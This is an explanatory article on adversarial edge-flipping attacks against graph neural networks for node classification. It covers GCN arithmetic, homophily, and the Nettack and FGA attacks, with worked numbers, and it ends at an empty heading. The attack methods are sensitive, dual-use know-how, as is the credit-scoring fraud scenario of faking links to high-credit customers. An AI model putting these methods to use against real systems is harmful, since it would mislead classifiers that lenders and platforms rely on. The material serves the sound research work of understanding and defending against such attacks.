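# Edge-Rewiring Attacks on Graph Neural Networks

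## How a graph neural network classifies nodes, and what an attacker can change

A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as its input. One of its main uses is node classification, in which the model is given a single large graph and the correct classes of a few nodes, and predicts the classes of the others. Each prediction depends partly on the node's neighbors, so an attacker who adds or removes edges can change the prediction without changing the node's own data, called its features. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first published study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes have features. An edge-rewiring attack changes a small number of edges and leaves the nodes and their features unchanged.

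### Classifying papers by their words and citations

The standard example is a citation network, in which each paper is a node, each citation is an edge, the words in a paper are its features, and its topic is its label. Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN) in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* and tested it on three citation networks. The GCN is still a common target in attack experiments. The smallest of the three networks, Cora, has 2,708 papers on seven topics, with 5,429 citation links and a vocabulary of 1,433 words. Kipf and Welling ignored the direction of the citations. They gave the model labels for 20 papers per topic, 140 in total, and measured its accuracy on 1,000 others. On Pubmed, which has 19,717 papers on three topics, 20 per topic is only 60 labeled papers.

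Two tables hold the data. The adjacency matrix A has a one wherever two nodes share a link and a zero everywhere else. The feature matrix X has one row of features per node. A two-layer GCN computes

Z = softmax(Â σ(Â X W₁) W₂), with Â = D̃^(−1/2) (A + I) D̃^(−1/2).

In the first layer, multiplying X by W₁, a matrix of trainable weights, compresses each paper's 1,433 word entries into a short vector. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's vector with a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbors' vectors. The function σ, usually ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. In the second layer, W₂ turns the short vectors into one score per class, and Â combines each node's scores with its neighbors' scores in the same way. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the most probable class is the prediction. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ so that the labeled nodes get high probabilities for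 their correct classes.

The links enter the computation only through Â. Adding the identity matrix I gives every node a link to itself, so that its sum includes its own features. The diagonal matrix D̃ holds each node's number of links, including the self-link. The factors on either side of A + I scale the weights by these numbers, so a neighbor u enters v's sum with weight 1/√(d̃ᵥd̃ᵤ). If v is a paper with three citation links, then d̃ᵥ = 4 and its own vector has weight 1/4. A neighbor with no other links has weight 1/√8, about 0.35, which is more than the paper's own weight. A neighbor with 99 links has weight 0.05. These weights depend only on the link counts, so training doesn't change them, and a GCN has no parameter with which it could learn to discount a suspicious link.

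Each multiplication by Â carries information across one link. The first layer mixes a node's features with its neighbors' features, and the second layer mixes the resulting vectors, so the prediction depends on the features of nodes up to two links away. A GCN with k layers reaches k links. Links slightly further out also matter, because the weight of a node two links away depends on how many links it has. But if the trained weights stay fixed, adding or removing a link between two nodes that are both more than two links from v has no effect on the prediction for v. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025), a search-based attack, uses this fact to discard such changes.

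Using the links between nodes can make classification much more accurate. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer network that ignores the links reached 56 percent accuracy, while a two-layer GCN, which uses them, reached 80 percent. An attacker who corrupts the links tries to remove that gain, and can even push the GCN's accuracy below that of the network that ignores them.

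### Homophily, and two meanings of "dissimilar"

Averaging over neighbors works best when neighbors tend to belong to the same class. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Heimann and colleagues, 2020) measures this tendency with the edge homophily ratio h, the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. A graph shows homophily when h is near 1 and heterophily when h is near 0. Citation networks tend toward homophily because papers mostly cite papers in their own field, whereas dating networks tend toward heterophily because most links join people of opposite genders. An edge that joins nodes of different classes is called an inter-class edge.

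Zhu and colleagues trained a GCN and a neural network that ignores links on the same graphs, with about half the nodes labeled. The table gives some of their results. Chameleon and Squirrel are graphs of Wikipedia pages, and Texas is a small graph of university web pages.

| Graph | Nodes | h | GCN accuracy (%) | Accuracy without links (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 2,708 | 0.81 | 87.3 | 74.8 |
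| Pubmed | 19,717 | 0.80 | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 0.74 | 76.7 | 72.4 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 0.23 | 59.8 | 46.4 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 0.22 | 36.9 | 29.7 |
| Texas | 183 | 0.11 | 59.5 | 81.9 |

With this many labels, the links add about 12 points on Cora and less than one on Pubmed, although the two graphs have nearly the same h. On Texas, the GCN does far worse than a model that doesn't use the links. On Chameleon and Squirrel, the GCN gains from the links even though most edges join different classes. Zhu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using a synthetic version of Cora in which they could set h. At h = 0.7, the GCN reached 84.5 percent, against 71.7 for the network without links, and at h = 0.1 it reached 37.1, against 74.9.

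The ratio has a known flaw. Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, point out that it depends on the number of classes and their sizes. Their extreme case is a two-class dataset called questions, where h is 0.84. They prefer adjusted homophily, which subtracts the agreement that random linking would produce:

h_adj = (h − Σₖ pₖ²) / (1 − Σₖ pₖ²),

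where pₖ is the share of all edge ends that belong to class k. On questions this comes to 0.02, so the apparent homophily is almost entirely an effect of class sizes. On Cora it is 0.77, close to the raw value.

Writers on graph attacks call two nodes dissimilar when their labels differ or when their features differ, and they do not always say which they mean. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026), for instance, describes heterophily as most edges joining nodes with different labels or attributes. *RAW-GNN* (2022) separates the two with a formula that averages a similarity score over all edges. If the score is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, the average is h. If the score is the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors, the average measures homophily in features. For vectors that only record which words occur, cosine similarity is the number of shared words divided by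 the geometric mean of the two word counts, so two papers with 20 vocabulary words each and five in common score 0.25.

The two measures can give different results. Platonov and colleagues note that a graph can be heterophilous in labels and homophilous in features, or the reverse. This is also true of a single pair of nodes. A paper on neural networks and one on genetic algorithms may share much of their vocabulary, while two papers on the same topic may share very little. Anyone who has the feature matrix can compute the feature dissimilarity of any pair, but neither the attacker nor the defender knows the true labels of most nodes, so both have to use predicted labels, which may be wrong.

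### The attacker's problem

The attacker replaces A with a changed matrix A′. Write f for the victim model, θ for its trained weights, yᵥ for the correct label of node v, and T for the set of nodes under attack. The general problem is then

choose A′ to maximize Σ_{v∈T} ℓ(f_θ(A′, X)ᵥ, yᵥ), subject to Σ_{u<v} |Aᵤᵥ − A′ᵤᵥ| ≤ Δ.

Here ℓ is a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. The constraint limits the attacker to a budget of Δ edge flips, each of which adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one. A common loss is based on the classification margin, which is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. The model misclassifies the node when the margin is negative, so the attacker tries to push the margin below zero.

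Each entry of the adjacency matrix A is either zero or one, so an attacker can't make the small continuous adjustments that work against image classifiers and must choose a set of node pairs to flip. Cora has about 3.67 million pairs of nodes, and only some 5,400 of them have an edge, so nearly every possible flip adds an edge. With a budget of five flips, there are roughly 5 × 10³⁰ possible sets.

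"Rewiring" in the loose sense means any such set of flips. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring*, use the word strictly for an operation that deletes a node's edge to one neighbor and links that node to another that was two steps away. The total number of edges and the first node's own link count stay the same, which Ma and colleagues argue makes the change harder to notice. Each rewiring takes two flips, so half of an attacker's flips must be deletions, even if the attacker would rather only add edges. Ma and colleagues designed the operation for attacks on whole-graph classification, while attacks on node classification mostly allow unpaired flips.

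The choice of the set T distinguishes targeted from global attacks. A targeted attack aims at one node or a small set of nodes. A global attack, sometimes called untargeted, aims to lower accuracy over all test nodes. Zügner and colleagues also distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, which the attacker controls, and require every flip to touch at least one attacker node. In a direct attack, the attacker controls the target. In an influencer attack, the attacker does not control the target and works through other nodes whose information still flows to it.

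A single overall budget can be very loose. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of Cora-ML, a citation network whose nodes average 5.68 links. A budget of 5 percent there permits 798 flips, enough to replace the entire neighborhoods of many nodes, so they also limit the flips at each node.

### Before training or after it

The formula doesn't specify which graph the victim uses to train θ. In an evasion attack, the victim trains on the clean graph and the attacker changes the graph afterwards, so θ stays fixed. In a poisoning attack, the victim trains on A′, so each flip also changes θ, and the attacker has to solve one optimization problem inside another.

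Poisoning is a more natural fit for citation benchmarks than evasion. In the usual setup, called transductive, the test nodes are already in the graph during training, with their features and links but without their labels. The model therefore trains on the same graph that it classifies, including any changes an attacker has already made. Zügner and colleagues concluded from this that evasion attacks, which assume fixed weights, are not realistic here.

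Gosch and colleagues raise the sharper objection that if the victim trains on the clean graph and the attacker then changes some edges among the same nodes, the defender can keep a copy of the clean graph and use it for every prediction. The predictions and their accuracy stay the same, so any GNN can reach perfect robustness by memorizing the graph. This fails against poisoning, because the defender never had a clean copy. It also fails when the graph legitimately grows after training, so this inductive setting is the one in which an evasion attack makes sense. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model trains on the training nodes and the edges among them, and sees the test nodes and their edges only at test time.

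Many experiments nevertheless run evasion attacks on transductive benchmarks. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) did so, then retrained the victim models on the same altered graphs. With Nettack, the attack of Zügner and colleagues, a single flip per target produced a misclassification rate of 27.8 percent with fixed weights and 32.5 percent after retraining, averaged across three homophilous graphs and four undefended models. The fixed-weight figure assumes that the defender does not use the clean copy of the graph.

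### What the attacker knows

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the victim model's trained weights. A gray-box attacker has the graph, the features and the training labels but not the weights, so it trains a surrogate model, attacks that, and relies on the same attack also harming the victim. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the training labels, but can see the graph and features and query the victim for its outputs. Ngo and colleagues chose the gray-box setting as a compromise between realism and a useful test of weaknesses.

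How realistic edge rewiring is depends on the application. Jin and colleagues give the example of credit scoring, where a fraudster fakes connections with several high-credit customers so that the model classifies the fraudster as high-credit too. The fraudster needs control of one account, or a few hijacked ones, and a way to create links from it. Creating links is easy on a site where anyone can follow or review anyone else, but harder where the other party must accept each link. The fraudster can also drop the account's own links but cannot delete a link between two strangers, so most of the flips that the formula allows are unavailable.

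The knowledge requirement is harder to meet, because a gray-box attack on the lender would need the whole customer network and the lender's list of confirmed fraudsters, and an outsider will seldom have either. Zügner and colleagues assume full knowledge of the data to measure the worst case, and report that their attack still succeeds when the attacker sees only part of the graph. If the lender scores a new account with an existing model, the fake links are an evasion attack in an inductive setting. If it retrains on its updated records every month, they become a poisoning attack on the next model.

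## Why an edge between dissimilar nodes does damage

An attacker on Cora can choose among millions of edge flips, but attack algorithms mostly add edges between nodes that have little in common. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that several attacks on citation networks added edges more often than they removed them, and tended to connect the target to nodes with different features and labels.

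Wu and colleagues compared features using Jaccard similarity, which for two papers is the number of words they share divided by the number that appear in either. One of their targets, node 200, had three neighbors. Nettack removed its edge to a paper with a similarity of 0.113, which counts as similar in data this sparse, and added edges to two papers that shared no words with it. Nettack was also allowed to change the words of papers in this run, but it changed none. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a new edge alters every entry of the target's averaged vector, while a changed word alters only one.

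Wu and colleagues also checked, on a single node, whether the added edges caused the error. They chose the node that a GCN had classified correctly with the highest confidence. After Nettack's changes, a GCN put it in the wrong class with a confidence of 0.998. They then let training adjust the weight of every edge, which an ordinary GCN can't do. Training gave low weights to most of the edges between dissimilar papers, and the node returned to its correct class with a confidence of 0.912.

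Later and stronger attacks also mostly add edges. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) tested a plain GCN and a range of defended models with adaptive attacks, which optimize their edge flips against the specific model being attacked. For each model, the strongest attacks mostly added edges.

### Adding and deleting as votes

*What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains the preference with a simplified model in which a node's neighbors vote on its class. If the node has n₁ neighbors of its own class and a smaller number, n₂, of one other class, the model predicts the node's own class with confidence n₁/(n₁ + n₂). An attacker can lower this confidence only by adding a neighbor of the wrong class or deleting a neighbor of the right class. With n₁ = 4 and n₂ = 1, the confidence starts at 4/5, or 0.80. Adding a wrong-class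 neighbor lowers it to 4/6, or 0.67, while deleting a right-class neighbor lowers it only to 3/4, or 0.75.

Many attacks never make this comparison between whole flips. They treat each zero or one in the adjacency matrix as a number that could vary continuously, compute how fast the loss would rise if that number moved slightly, and flip the entry with the fastest rise. This rate is the gradient. To see what it favors, let the attacker either add a wrong-class edge with a small weight δ or reduce the weight of a right-class edge from 1 to 1 − δ. The confidence becomes

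p_add = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂ + δ) or p_del = (n₁ − δ) / (n₁ + n₂ − δ).

Subtracting the second from the first gives

p_add − p_del = δ (n₂ − n₁ + δ) / ((n₁ + n₂)² − δ²).

When δ is tiny, the sign depends on n₂ − n₁, which is negative as long as the node's own class has the majority, so adding lowers the confidence more than deleting does. The confidence falls at a rate of n₁/(n₁ + n₂)² for adding and n₂/(n₁ + n₂)² for deleting. With n₁ = 4 and n₂ = 1, these rates are 0.16 and 0.04.

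Liu and colleagues state this as a general proposition. On an idealized graph, the best policy a gradient-based attacker can find is to link every unlinked pair of nodes with different labels and leave all other pairs alone. For real graphs, they claim only a high probability that the attack adds inter-class edges. Some nodes in real graphs are mislabeled, so two nodes with the same label may have very different features, and a limited budget allows only the few edges with the steepest gradients. In their attacks on Citeseer and Cora-ML, homophily fell nearly as fast as possible, and they designed a separate loss to limit this visible side effect.

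The proposition is stronger than the derivation supports. Once the added neighbors outnumber the original ones (n₂ > n₁), the inequality reverses and the same gradient favors deletion. In graphs with low homophily, many nodes start with n₂ > n₁.

The bigger problem is that an attacker can only add whole edges. Adding one edge means δ = 1, so the numerator becomes n₂ − n₁ + 1, which is zero when the majority leads by one vote.

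| Own-class neighbors | Other-class neighbors | Confidence before | After adding one | After deleting one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

At three votes against two, adding an edge and deleting one both produce a tie, although the gradient for adding is 1.5 times as steep (0.12 against 0.08). The lead determines the class, whatever the confidence. From four against one, adding gives four against two and deleting gives three against one. Both leave a lead of two votes, so the attacker needs two more flips of either kind to reach a tie. The voting model therefore explains why a gradient-based attack tends to add edges rather than delete them, but it doesn't show that adding is generally the stronger move.

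Zügner and colleagues found a similar gap in a GCN when they plotted the gradient for entries of the adjacency matrix against the actual change in loss from flipping them. The two often disagreed, sometimes even in sign. Nettack therefore computes the exact change in its surrogate model's loss for every candidate flip. But it also favors adding edges, so the preference must have causes other than the gradient.

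The last row of the table shows one of them. When all of a node's neighbors belong to the same class, no number of deletions can give another class a majority. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which explains predictions by finding the smallest change that would reverse them, gives formal conditions under which deletions fail and additions succeed. In its example, a loan requires an income above 5 and more than three links, so an applicant with an income of 6 and three links is rejected. Deleting links takes her further from the threshold, but adding one can get the loan approved.

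### More edges to add than to delete

The voting model also leaves out the fact that absent edges far outnumber present ones. In Zügner and colleagues' version of Cora-ML, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, the ratio is about 494 to 1. For a typical target, the attacker can choose among some 2,800 additions but only five or six deletions. Even if the average addition did no more harm than the average deletion, the most harmful addition would usually do more damage than the most harmful deletion because there are so many more additions to choose from.

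Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) measured the difference by exhaustive search in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*. They trained a two-layer GCN, kept its weights fixed, and tried every possible single flip at every node. The table gives the percentage of nodes whose predicted class changed under at least one flip.

| Graph | Adding one edge (%) | Deleting one edge (%) | Either (%) |
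| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 79.57 | 14.26 | 79.57 |
| Citeseer | 84.66 | 13.77 | 84.66 |

The first and last columns are equal, so an addition could change every node that a deletion could. One of the Cora nodes whose predicted class changed had 12 links, and every node within two links of it was in the same class. These figures compare the best of roughly 2,480 additions with the best of about four deletions, since nodes in Chen and colleagues' version of Cora average about four links. They show how much more an attacker can achieve by adding edges than by deleting them, but give little indication of how harmful a typical added edge is.

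A typical added edge is much less harmful than a well-chosen one, even when it joins different classes. Zügner and colleagues compared Nettack with a baseline that links the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes. Each attack could make as many changes as the target had links, plus two, and they retrained the GCN after each attack. On Cora-ML, the GCN classified 90 percent of the targets correctly before any attack, 61 percent after the random additions, and 1 percent after Nettack, which could also alter features.

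Vote counts may partly explain the 61 percent. On Cora-ML, random wrong-class neighbors come from six different classes, so the target's own class can lose its majority and still have the most votes. On a network of political blogs with only two classes, every random addition supports the same rival, and the baseline left 36 percent of the targets correct. The comparison is imperfect because the blogs have no features, but it fits the idea that an attacker does best by concentrating the added edges on one rival class.

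Adding edges is often easier in practice as well. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) point out in *EDoG* that an author can add links to a citation network by citing other papers but can't delete other authors' citations. They also found that attacks that added edges succeeded more often than attacks that deleted them.

### How far one neighbor can pull an average

In a vote, every neighbor counts the same. A GCN averages numbers, and some neighbors have more extreme numbers than others. To keep the arithmetic simple, reduce each node to a single value, its score for the target's correct class minus its score for a rival class, and ignore the GCN's weights for now. Suppose that the target and its three neighbors each have the value +1. If the attacker inserts k neighbors with the value −1, the average becomes

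(4 − k) / (4 + k),

which reaches zero at k = 4. If the attacker can find neighbors with the value −2, the average is (4 − 2k)/(4 + k) and two of them are enough. Such a neighbor might be a paper whose abstract is full of words typical of the rival topic. Deleting any of the three original neighbors leaves the average at exactly 1.

The average is much harder to shift when the target has 30 neighbors. The original values sum to 31, so inserting k neighbors with value −1 makes the average (31 − k)/(31 + k).

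| Original neighbors | Average after one insertion at −1 | Average after one insertion at −2 | Insertions needed at −1 | Insertions needed at −2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 31 | 16 |

The last two columns give the number of insertions that bring the average to zero or below. A fixed budget of five flips is more than enough for the first target but far too small for the second. Zügner and colleagues set the budget to the target's number of links plus two, which is one more than the averaging example needs for a tie when the inserted neighbors have the value −1. With this budget, well-connected nodes lost almost all of their advantage. After Nettack's changes, the model still correctly classified 0.3 percent of the targets with one to five links and 5 percent of those with more than 100.

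"Dissimilar" can mean differing in features or differing in class, and the example helps to separate the two. The neighbor's class scores pull the average down, and those scores depend on which words the paper contains. Two papers can share much general vocabulary and still have scores of opposite sign, because the trained weights give general vocabulary little influence. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* tested adaptive attacks on several defended models, including a GCN that first removes edges between nodes with low Jaccard similarity. The attacks had to choose more similar pairs to get past this filter, yet those pairs were as likely to differ in class as the pairs chosen against an undefended GCN. Harmful edges therefore commonly, but not always, join nodes with dissimilar features.

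Averaging also makes harmful neighbors harder for the attacker to identify, because each round makes connected nodes more alike. Liu and colleagues therefore designed a surrogate model that passes on the raw features along with the averaged ones.

### Why neighbors with few links count for more

A GCN doesn't take a plain average, because the weights in Â are larger for neighbors with few links. To see how much this changes the averaging example, suppose the target's three original neighbors have three links each, the target and those neighbors all have the value +1, and every inserted neighbor has the value −1. Four inserted neighbors are enough to push the weighted sum below zero if each had one link before the attack, but it takes 18 if each had 99.

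*GUARD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) derives the same effect for gradients. In a one-layer GCN, the gradient for adding an edge is a fraction. The numerator is large when the candidate neighbor scores poorly for the target's correct class, and the denominator is the square root of the candidate's number of links. If two candidates have equal scores, one with 2 links gets about seven times the gradient of one with 100.

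Li and colleagues then ran three gradient-based attacks on many targets in Cora and Pubmed and counted how often the attacks chose each node as a new neighbor. Fifty nodes accounted for nearly 90 percent of the choices on Cora and 80 percent on Pubmed, and most of the frequently chosen nodes had at most two links. The formula helps explain this repetition, since it depends on the target mainly through the target's class and current prediction. The same few candidates therefore rank highest for many targets.

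*Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) also found, on Cora, that edges to nodes with few links or dissimilar features did more damage. The correlation between damage and the number of links was weak, at −0.15, so the number of links is one influence among several. *Structack* (2021) added edges between random pairs of nodes, trained a GCN on the resulting graph, and found that accuracy fell further when both nodes had few links.

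### The average as a fragile summary

Chen and colleagues trace the weakness to averaging itself. They use a measure from robust statistics called the breakdown point, which is the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can move a summary arbitrarily far. One bad input is enough to do this to an average, because a single infinite value makes the average infinite. A node that averages n values, including its own, has a breakdown point of 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible. The GCN's weighted average has the same weakness because every neighbor's weight is positive.

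The median has a breakdown point of 1/2. In the example with four values of +1, one inserted neighbor at −1,000 drags the average down to −199, while the median stays at +1. The attacker has to insert four neighbors to move the median, however extreme their values are. A trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging, is more robust than the average but less robust than the median. Chen and colleagues also use the breakdown point to explain why adding edges is more effective than deleting them. Removing finite values from an average always leaves a finite average, so deletion can't cause a breakdown.

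Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real nodes don't have infinite features, but argue that a sufficiently different neighbor is enough. They cite their finding that a single added edge can change the prediction for about 80 percent of nodes. Still, the measure is a poor guide to how many edges an attack needs. It assigns one insertion to every average, whether the node has 3 neighbors or 30. With bounded values, the node with 3 neighbors needs 4 insertions at −1, and the node with 30 needs 31.

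A better argument for their account is an experiment that replaced the weighted average in a GCN with a median and left the rest of the model unchanged. They attacked 1,000 test nodes with Nettack, with one to five flips per target and the model's weights fixed. Their robustness score multiplies the accuracy at each number of flips by that number and adds the results, so a model with perfect accuracy would score 15.

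| Graph | Clean accuracy, GCN (%) | Clean accuracy, median (%) | Robustness score, GCN | Robustness score, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 86.6 | 87.0 | 2.05 | 4.59 |
| Cora-ML | 86.0 | 86.1 | 2.95 | 5.68 |
| Citeseer | 71.2 | 72.4 | 1.98 | 3.67 |
| Pubmed | 85.7 | 86.0 | 1.14 | 3.71 |

The median roughly doubles the score on three graphs and triples it on Pubmed without lowering clean accuracy, so the average is clearly part of the problem. But even 5.68 is far below 15. A median limits the effect of extreme neighbors, but an attacker can still distort it by inserting enough of them. A node with two neighbors has only three values to summarize, including its own, so three inserted neighbors already make up half the total. Nettack also chooses its edge flips using a simplified GCN, so an attack designed for the median could well lower these scores. *Robustness of Graph Neural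 Networks at Scale* (2021) proposes a smoother version, the Soft Median, and proves that its breakdown point also approaches 1/2 as the number of neighbors grows.

The same explanation applies to indirect attacks, which leave the target's own links unchanged. An edge added to one of the target's neighbors distorts that neighbor's average in the first layer, and the distorted vector enters the target's average in the second. By then the original neighbors have diluted the distortion, so it does less damage. On Cora, the ordinary GCN scored 9.50 against indirect attacks and 2.05 against direct ones.

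## Changing the prediction for one chosen node

An attacker who knows that dissimilar neighbors do the most damage still has thousands of candidates to rank. Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues published in 2018, ranks them by computing how each possible edge flip would change the target node's scores in a simplified copy of the attacked model. Many later attacks on single nodes borrow this simplified model or use Nettack as a baseline.

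### A linear stand-in for the victim

Ideally, the attacker would test each possible flip by retraining the victim with it and measuring how far the target's margin moved. On Cora-ML, that means up to 2,809 training runs to choose the first flip for a single target. Nettack avoids this by training one surrogate on the clean graph and keeping its weights fixed while choosing all the flips. The victim then trains on the modified graph.

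The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the function σ between its layers. The two weight matrices then sit side by side and merge into one matrix, W, which leaves

Z′ = softmax(Â²XW).

Softmax divides a node's exponentiated scores by a total that is the same for every class. The difference between two log-probabilities is therefore just the difference between two scores, and the attack can ignore softmax. For a target t whose original class is c₀, Nettack maximizes the surrogate loss

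L(A′) = max_{c≠c₀} [Â′²XW]ₜ꜀ − [Â′²XW]ₜ꜀₀,

where Â′ is the normalized matrix after the attack. This is the surrogate's best score for a wrong class minus its score for the original class, or the classification margin with its sign reversed. A positive value means that the surrogate now gets the target wrong.

The attack runs as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and fix W.
2. List the allowed flips. Each must touch a node that the attacker controls, and must also pass a statistical test that keeps the distribution of link counts close to the original.
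3. Compute L for the graph that each flip would produce.
4. Apply the flip with the highest L, then return to step 2 with the changed graph until the budget Δ is spent.

Nettack can also change features, such as the words in a paper. In each round it compares the best edge flip with the best feature change and applies whichever gives the higher loss.

Nettack is greedy: it picks the best single flip at each step and never undoes it. Choosing five flips at one Cora-ML target this way takes about 14,000 evaluations, while checking every possible set of five would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁵. But it can miss a pair of flips that have little effect separately and a large effect together.

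### Why one row is enough

Edge flips don't affect XW, so Nettack computes it once. It has one row per node, containing that node's scores before any averaging. The target's final scores are a weighted sum of these rows, and the weights are the entries in the target's row of Â². Nettack can ignore every other row. For the target t and another node v, the weight is

[Â²]ₜᵥ = (1/√(d̃ₜd̃ᵥ)) · (aₜᵥ/d̃ₜ + aₜᵥ/d̃ᵥ + Σₖ aₜₖaₖᵥ/d̃ₖ),

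where aₜᵥ is 1 if t and v have a link and 0 otherwise, and d̃ is a node's link count including its self-link. The first two terms come from a direct link. The sum adds 1/d̃ₖ for every neighbor k that t and v share. If v is more than two links away, all the terms are zero, so most of the row is empty.

A flip between nodes m and n changes two entries of the adjacency matrix, Aₘₙ and Aₙₘ, and the link counts of both nodes. To update a weight, Nettack multiplies it by the old square root, subtracts the few terms that involve the flipped edge or the old link counts, adds their new values, and divides by the new square root. The other terms in the sum don't change, so each update takes a small, fixed amount of work regardless of the graph's size.

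As an example of the scoring, suppose that the target t is linked to two papers, a and b, which have no other links. There are two classes, and a paper's gap is its score in XW for t's true class minus its score for the other class. The gaps of t, a and b are all +1. The target's own weight is 0.44 and its neighbors have weights of 0.34 each, so its margin is 0.44 + 0.34 + 0.34 = 1.12. Elsewhere in the graph, a paper p is linked only to p′, and both have a gap of −1.

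| Flip | Margin of t afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Delete the link between t and a | 1.00 |
| Add a link between a and p | 0.84 |
| Add a link between t and p | 0.64 |

Nettack would link t to p. This gives p a weight of 0.17 and p′, now two links from t, a weight of 0.12. It also raises t's link count, which cuts the weights of a and b to 0.27. If the graph contains more pairs like p and p′, adding three more such links takes the margin to 0.33, 0.10 and then −0.07, so the surrogate's prediction changes on the fourth flip.

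For an attacker who controls s nodes, the running time grows as

Δ · s · (N · h + D),

where N is the number of nodes, h is the number of nodes within two links of the target, and D is the number of features. In each of Δ rounds, each controlled node has up to N possible partners, and scoring a partner means updating up to h weights. Feature changes take constant time each. The time is therefore linear in the number of flips, but a dense graph is expensive because h is large.

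### Direct and influencer attacks

In a direct attack, every edge flip adds or removes one of the target's own links, while an indirect or "influencer" attack changes the links of other nodes. In the conference slides of Zügner and colleagues, a site owner buying followers is an example of a direct attack, and someone hijacking the accounts of the target's friends is an example of an indirect one.

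The link between a and p in the example is an influencer flip. It lowers the margin only to 0.84, while the direct addition lowers it to 0.64, because p's scores now reach t only through a, and p′ is too far from t to count. Linking p to a still lowers the margin more than deleting one of t's own links. In Zügner and colleagues' experiments, the influencer attack controlled five randomly chosen neighbors of the target.

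### Ranking edge flips by gradient

Scoring every flip exactly is slow, and the method works only because the surrogate is so simple. *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the gradient of an ordinary two-layer GCN. The attack, FGA, trains the GCN and defines the target's loss as minus the logarithm of the probability of its true class. It then computes gᵢⱼ, the rate at which this loss rises with each entry Aᵢⱼ of the adjacency matrix. One pass through the network gives the rates for all pairs of nodes.

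Links have no direction here, so FGA averages gᵢⱼ and gⱼᵢ. Strengthening the link would raise the loss if the average is positive, and weakening it would if the average is negative. FGA picks the pair with the largest absolute value, skipping any pair where the indicated change is impossible, such as adding a link that already exists. It adds or deletes that link, recomputes the gradients on the changed graph, and repeats. Chen and colleagues tested a direct version, an indirect version that leaves the target's own links alone, and an unlimited version that can add or delete any link.

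Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, who adapt FGA to distort a model's confidence without changing its predicted classes, write the estimate behind it as

ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂Aᵢⱼ) · ΔAᵢⱼ,

where ΔAᵢⱼ is +1 for an addition and −1 for a deletion. The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from no edge to a whole edge. As the plots by Zügner and colleagues showed, the result can even have the wrong sign, which would lead an attacker to reject harmful flips or make helpful ones.

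In the example graph, extrapolating the gradient of the surrogate's margin overestimates the effect of linking t to p. It predicts that the margin would fall from 1.12 to 0.19, but the margin actually falls to 0.64. It also misses most of the effect of deleting the link to a, predicting a margin of 1.11 when the actual margin is 1.00.

Now take a paper q with no links to other papers and a gap of +0.55, so it mildly favors t's true class. Judging by the gradient, linking t to q would raise the margin to 1.16, but the link actually lowers it to 1.11. The gradient measures the effect of an edge of almost no weight, which leaves q's link count at essentially 1, from its self-link. A full edge raises that count to 2, which roughly halves q's influence. The remaining support from q is too small to offset the weight that t's other neighbors lose.

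Feature changes don't have this problem because the surrogate's scores are linear in X. The gradient therefore gives the exact effect of changing a word, as long as the strongest rival class stays the same. The scores aren't linear in the edges, which enter through Â² and also change the link counts in its denominators.

An attack can be effective even if it misjudges individual flips, because the attacker needs only a few good ones near the top of the ranking. Chen and colleagues found that FGA did better than Nettack when they attacked 20 randomly chosen nodes per class and retrained the GCN on the changed graph. The table gives the percentage of targets whose predicted class each attack changed within 20 link changes. The average number of link changes is in brackets, with a failed attack counted as 20.

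| Graph | FGA, direct | FGA, indirect | Nettack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 100 (3.2) | 88 (6.8) | 93 (6.1) |
| Citeseer | 100 (3.9) | 91 (7.7) | 88 (6.9) |
| Polblogs | 86 (8.8) | 26 (17.6) | 83 (11.9) |

Zügner and colleagues had found the opposite when they compared Nettack with a different gradient baseline, adapted from the Fast Gradient Sign Method for attacking image classifiers. Chen and colleagues' comparison favors FGA in one respect, because FGA takes its gradients from the same kind of GCN that it attacks, whereas Nettack chooses its changes using a linear approximation. They also limited Nettack to changing links, and those changes still had to pass the test on link counts. Each group found its own method stronger, and neither comparison shows which way of ranking flips is better in general.

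### The 2018 experiments

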